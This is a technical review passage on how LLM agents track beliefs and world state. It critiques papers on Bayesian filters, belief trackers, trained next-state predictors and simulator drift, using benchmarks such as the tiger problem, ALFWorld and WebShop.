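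Updating beliefs and making predictions helped CoBel-World's agents more than the notation they used for beliefs. On C-WAH with symbolic observations, the agents needed 52 steps with the notation, 55 with beliefs in ordinary prose, and 68 without the updates and predictions, which was more than CoELA or CaPo needed. Szlatincsán and colleagues found that agents on PARTNR finished fewer tasks when they had to predict their partner's next action. Those agents couldn't talk, whereas a CoBel-World agent can ask its partner about a conflict it has predicted.

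Recording a report as Bob's belief preserves its source, which might have helped the household robots with their kettle. But Alice also uses his messages to update her own beliefs about the house, so a false report can still be recorded there as fact. According to the paper's formulas, she updates her beliefs about Bob only from his messages, so if she saw him walk into the room where the apple is, she wouldn't infer that he now knows its location.

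Wang and colleagues call the procedure Bayesian, but the beliefs carry no probabilities, so there is no stated certainty to check against the facts. They also didn't compare the beliefs with the simulator's true state or with what the partner had seen. An agent might stay silent because it believes its partner already knows something, and counting messages can't show whether that belief is correct. Their analysis of failures includes runs in which the model invented a fact, wrote it into the notation and then acted on it.

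## Filters and predictive models outside the conversation

An agent that lists its beliefs one by one can learn that the cup is in the study and still look for the plate in the kitchen, even if both are on the same tray. A program that stores a probability for every complete arrangement of the house avoids this mistake. Before the camera shows the cup in the study, the program gives 90% to "both in the kitchen", 10% to "both in the study", and zero to every arrangement that separates them. The picture rules out the first arrangement, so the probability that both are in the study rises to 100%.

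*Belief-State Engine* describes an agent that leaves its bookkeeping to a program of this kind, known as a filter. Each step has three parts:

1. The filter takes the agent's last action and the new observation and applies the Bayesian update.
2. It writes out the possible states and their probabilities as a table.
3. The language model receives this table and a fixed description of the task, and chooses an action.

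The model never sees a transcript, and every call starts afresh.

The paper proves several guarantees for this arrangement, provided the filter has the right transition and observation probabilities. If two histories support the same belief, the model has the same chance of choosing each action after either one, even if their transcripts would have been very different. If no evidence can separate two states, they keep equal probabilities, so the agent can't drift towards one of them. The paper remarks that the combined agent inherits the optimality guarantees of classical planners, but the theorem only covers the information the model receives, and a model with a perfect belief can still pick the wrong action.

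The guarantees no longer hold if the model also sees the transcript, because its choices could then depend on irrelevant wording. But hiding the transcript could prevent the model from detecting the filter's errors.

### Two doors and a tiger

The main test is a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

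After one reading, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe. Opening it would earn $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$ points on average, so it is better to pay for another reading. If the second reading agrees with the first, the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx0.97,$$

and opening the door is now worth about 6.7 points.

The experiment compared three agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, over 40 games each. One saw only the latest observation, one kept a belief in ordinary language, and one received the filter's probabilities. The agents seem to have received an observation at the start of each game without having to listen for it, since two of them never listened and still did much better than chance.

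| | Latest observation | Belief in words | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the safe door | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average number of listens | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |

An agent that always waited until it was 97% sure would need about 1.7 listens on average after the free reading, so the agent with the filter behaved roughly as it should. The difference in behaviour is clear, but its effect on the results is less clear. In a separate set of 25 games, the same agent with the same settings opened the safe door only 84% of the time and lost 9.2 points on average. The paper states that only the filter agent's confidence interval excludes zero, but the interval in its table runs from −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero.

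The result is also weak evidence against keeping beliefs in words. The agent that did this opened a door on its first turn in every game, so it never had a second reading to combine with the first. The experiment shows that the agent failed to gather evidence, but not whether it would have tracked that evidence correctly.

The larger task has six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, so there are 64 possible states. The agent can scan a computer, which may give a wrong result, or attack it. The agent that expressed its belief in words had the highest average return (7.9, against −2.8 with the filter and −5.4 with only the latest observation), but the differences could easily be due to chance. The filter agent broke into slightly more computers, 2.5 on average against 2.4 for the agent that used words.

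The paper reports two comparison methods instead of the six promised in its abstract, three variations of the design instead of ten, and omits the promised repeat with an open model. It attributes this to the cost of the calls.

A more serious limitation for studying state drift is that nothing changes out of sight in either task. The tiger stays put until the agent opens a door, and the software for the larger task doesn't yet simulate any changes to the computers. The prediction step therefore had no changes to predict, and removing it made no clear difference. Removing the observation step hurt performance badly. In the tiger game, the agent then stayed at even odds and kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games. These experiments support using a filter to combine uncertain evidence, but they don't test whether it keeps an agent's beliefs current when something changes out of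 sight.

### The filter needs the right model

A filter calculates precisely from whatever model it has, even a wrong one. Suppose the readings in the tiger game are only 60% accurate, but the filter is still set to 85%. After two readings that point to the same door, it gives a 97% chance that the tiger is there, while the correct figure is $0.36/(0.36+0.16)\approx69\%$. Opening the other door then loses about 24 points on average. The language model can't detect the error, because the table it receives looks just like a correct one.

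The cup example shows how a filter can drift. If the filter's model assumes that nobody ever moves things, it will keep "the cup is in the kitchen" at 100% for as long as nobody looks, just like the written note. If the cup is later seen in the study, the model gives that sighting a probability of zero, so the update would have to divide by zero. The engine records such events for a human operator and continues with a fallback belief. These records can reveal a model that treats real events as impossible, but usually not one that only gets their frequency wrong.

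*Belief-State Engine* acknowledges that no guarantee holds if the model is wrong. It suggests treating the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state or learning them from data, but tests neither approach.

The other obstacle is the number of possible states. Six computers with two conditions each have 64 joint states, but twenty have more than a million, and a full prediction step would then need about a trillion multiplications. Larger problems need approximations, such as tracking a sample of possible states or treating some parts as independent. Boyen and Koller's analysis of accumulated errors applies to the second approximation. For an office workspace, a developer would also have to define the possible states before using a filter.

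### Does an agent choose better if it can ask?

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* tests whether a language model benefits from access to an accurate, ready-made filter. The researchers wrote trackers by hand for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only what is in front of it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

At any time, the agent can ask the tracker where an object is without using up a step. In ALFWorld, the tracker starts by giving equal probability to every place the game might have put the object. If there are five, each gets 20%. When the agent finds the first one empty, the other four rise to 25% each. When it finds the object, that place gets 100%.

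Some agents also had a checker that warned them about invalid actions before they took them. Agents with both the checker and access to beliefs did better than agents with neither in every combination of model, prompt format and environment. Sonnet already solved most tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so it finished only slightly faster there. Access to beliefs helped it substantially in BabyAI, where it had more room to improve.

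The tracker also records what the agent has seen, and that record alone could explain the gains. The researchers therefore tested a version that reported past observations but gave no probabilities for objects the agent hadn't found. Llama and Qwen consistently did better with the full tracker.

But the full tracker also included the game's rules for where each object can be. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the tracker, it searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of steps, although the game never puts eggs in some of those places. With the tracker, which listed only the possible places, it eventually found the egg. Testing a memory that also included the placement rules would show how much of the gain comes from representing uncertainty and how much from the rules.

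A further experiment tested the value of the probabilities alone. The researchers changed ALFWorld so that objects were more likely to be in some places than in others. Both groups of agents could ask for a list of the remaining places, but only one group saw the probabilities. Both ended up with similar success, but the agents with probabilities succeeded sooner. This is to be expected, since an agent with enough time finds the object in any search order, but starting with the most likely places shortens the search. With five possible places and the distribution used in the experiment, that order finds the object after 2.0 places on average, compared with 3.0 in random order.

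These trackers rely on rules that the researchers took from the games, so they show that accurate beliefs are useful but not how to obtain them elsewhere. Access to a good model may not be enough either. The paper cites Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that agents with a perfect simulator often failed to consult it or misused its output.

### Teaching an agent to predict what comes next

If nobody can write down how an environment changes, a model can try to learn it from records of what happened. Two methods train the acting model on such records, which puts the knowledge in the model's parameters instead of in a program or a transcript.

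Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, separate working out the current state from predicting how it will change. Their method, SPA, has three stages:

1. The environment's software adds a plain description to the raw state. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, this gives the coordinates of the player, the boxes and the targets.
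2. The model plays and writes down what it thinks the current and next states are. The researchers replace these guesses with the true states and train the model on the corrected records.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the model to solve the puzzles.

These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model:

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
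| With state descriptions | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

How much each part contributes depends on the game. State descriptions account for about four fifths of the gain in Sokoban but only about a tenth in FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid with holes in the ice. When the researchers replaced the Sokoban coordinates with random ones in the same format, training collapsed, so the model needed the information in the coordinates, not just their format.

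SPA also needed the true states for training. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own uncorrected guesses instead, success in Sokoban fell to 39.2%, lower than with state descriptions but no prediction training. Most real environments have no software that reveals the true state, which limits where SPA can be used.

The trained model was still a poor simulator. In one analysis, its prediction accuracy rose from 31.9% to only 46.6% during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues therefore use prediction to prepare the agent for learning to act and don't have the agent plan with it. In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board, so "estimating the state" means reading the board correctly, which is easier than inferring something hidden. Each result comes from a single training run.

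*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the true state. The model predicts the environment's next reply, $\hat s$, and the software compares it with the reply that actually came, $s$. An embedding model $E$ turns each text into numbers, and the prediction earns a reward if the two have a high enough cosine similarity, the measure Cim and colleagues used to compare summaries:

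$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\big(E(\hat s),E(s)\big)<\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The model can therefore earn full credit for a correct prediction in different words. Training needs no expert demonstrations and no information about whether the agent completed its task.

This raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. A control model trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1%, so the gain came from learning to predict. When the researchers then trained the model to complete tasks, it reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% without the prediction stage. On τ²-bench, a later version of the simulated customer-service desk, Qwen3-8B reached 43.7% with the prediction stage and 38.0% without it.

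Learning to reproduce the replies word for word worked much worse, lowering success in ALFWorld to 2.8%. It didn't help even after training on the tasks.

The better predictors also made fewer basic mistakes. On τ²-bench, the share of tool calls with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. This is good evidence that the model learned how its tools work, but weaker evidence that it keeps track of a particular customer's order. A reward for closeness in meaning may not separate similar sentences like "the order is pending" and "the order is cancelled" well in a long reply.

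### Simulated runs drift too

A predictor can also stand in for the environment, with each predicted reply becoming part of the input for the next. This repeats the prediction step with no observation to correct it, so an early error can affect every later prediction.

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tens of thousands of recorded runs from each environment and let seven agents act in its simulations. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they act directly in the real environment.

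| | Replies predicted exactly | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Accuracy on single replies is a poor guide to reliability over whole runs. The simulator got fewer replies exactly right in TextWorld than in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but its TextWorld runs were much more reliable. This is partly because TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, so many of the mismatches were harmless.

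The averages also hide some serious failures. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated TextWorld run, but only 69% of those runs succeeded when replayed in the real game. The simulator scored high in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but its task was easier than the agent's because it received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed drawers.

WebShop is harder to simulate because a model can't infer a shop's search results from the conversation so far. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with one real set of search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

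A predictor is also safer to use for one step at a time, because each prediction then starts from a real history. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate it before buying. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks changed the context and made the agent behave in ways the simulator hadn't learned to predict. Another experiment in ScienceWorld also showed that a simulator's familiarity with agents' behavior matters. A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a consistency of 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini, while one trained on the runs of four different agents reached 0.81.

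In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) recorded drift directly by running automatic checks on the simulated state at every step. The study compared simulators that were ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, with simulators that were masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several passes. A masked diffusion model can therefore settle a later part of a reply before an earlier one.

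| Share of state checks passed | First five steps | After step 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion model (SDAR-8B) | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Left-to-right model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 96.1% | 89.4% |

The pass rates stayed high, but the failure rate rose by a factor of about 2.6 for the diffusion model and 2.7 for the other, so writing in a different order doesn't prevent drift. Some of the increase may be because only long runs reach step 26, and those may involve harder tasks. The figures also don't show how long an error lasts.

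When a language model judged 50 of the longer simulated runs, it rated the coherence of both the left-to-right and diffusion models above 4.5 out of 5. A reader looking for coherence could easily miss errors that a check of the state would catch. The left-to-right model mentioned things that weren't in the environment in 8.7% of turns, compared with 3.9% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model more often corrupted unique identifiers such as order numbers (2.9% of turns, compared with 0.6%), and a single wrong character can send an agent to the wrong order.

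A simulator can drift and still be useful for training. Deshpande trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model in simulations generated by the diffusion model, and its success rate in the real ALFWorld rose from 5.7% to 53.6%. An agent in training can learn from thousands of runs even if some are wrong, but an agent that relies on a simulation to know whether a customer's order still exists can't tolerate such errors.

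### Sharing a model or a plan in a team

All the experiments so far in this section used language models, either to act or to predict. The evidence is more mixed for teams and multiplayer games.

*PIANIST* (Light, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a plain-language description of a game into a program that specifies how the game changes and what each player can see. A search procedure then uses the program to simulate many possible continuations before choosing a move. The program applies the same rules every time, so they can't drift during a long simulation. But if the language model misunderstood a rule, every simulation will repeat the mistake. The method also suits games better than offices, since a game's description contains all its rules.

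The agents in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) are small neural networks rather than language models. They learn by reinforcement to divide up tasks in a grid world. Each agent uses a learned model to simulate what it is about to do, compresses the predicted path into a short message and sends it to its partner. As the task became more complex, these agents did better than agents that had to invent their own way of communicating.

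An agent can learn where its partner is about to go from a message about the partner's plan, but not from an observation. The household robots that had to guess each other's next action left jobs undone, and they wouldn't have had to guess if they had stated their plans. But a plan may rest on a false belief. A robot that wrongly thinks the kettle is in the entryway will announce a plan to fetch it from there, and its partner will go elsewhere. Hill and colleagues' result also can't show how language model agents would handle such messages, because their networks learned to send and read them together, while a language model has to interpret a teammate's sentence without that shared training.
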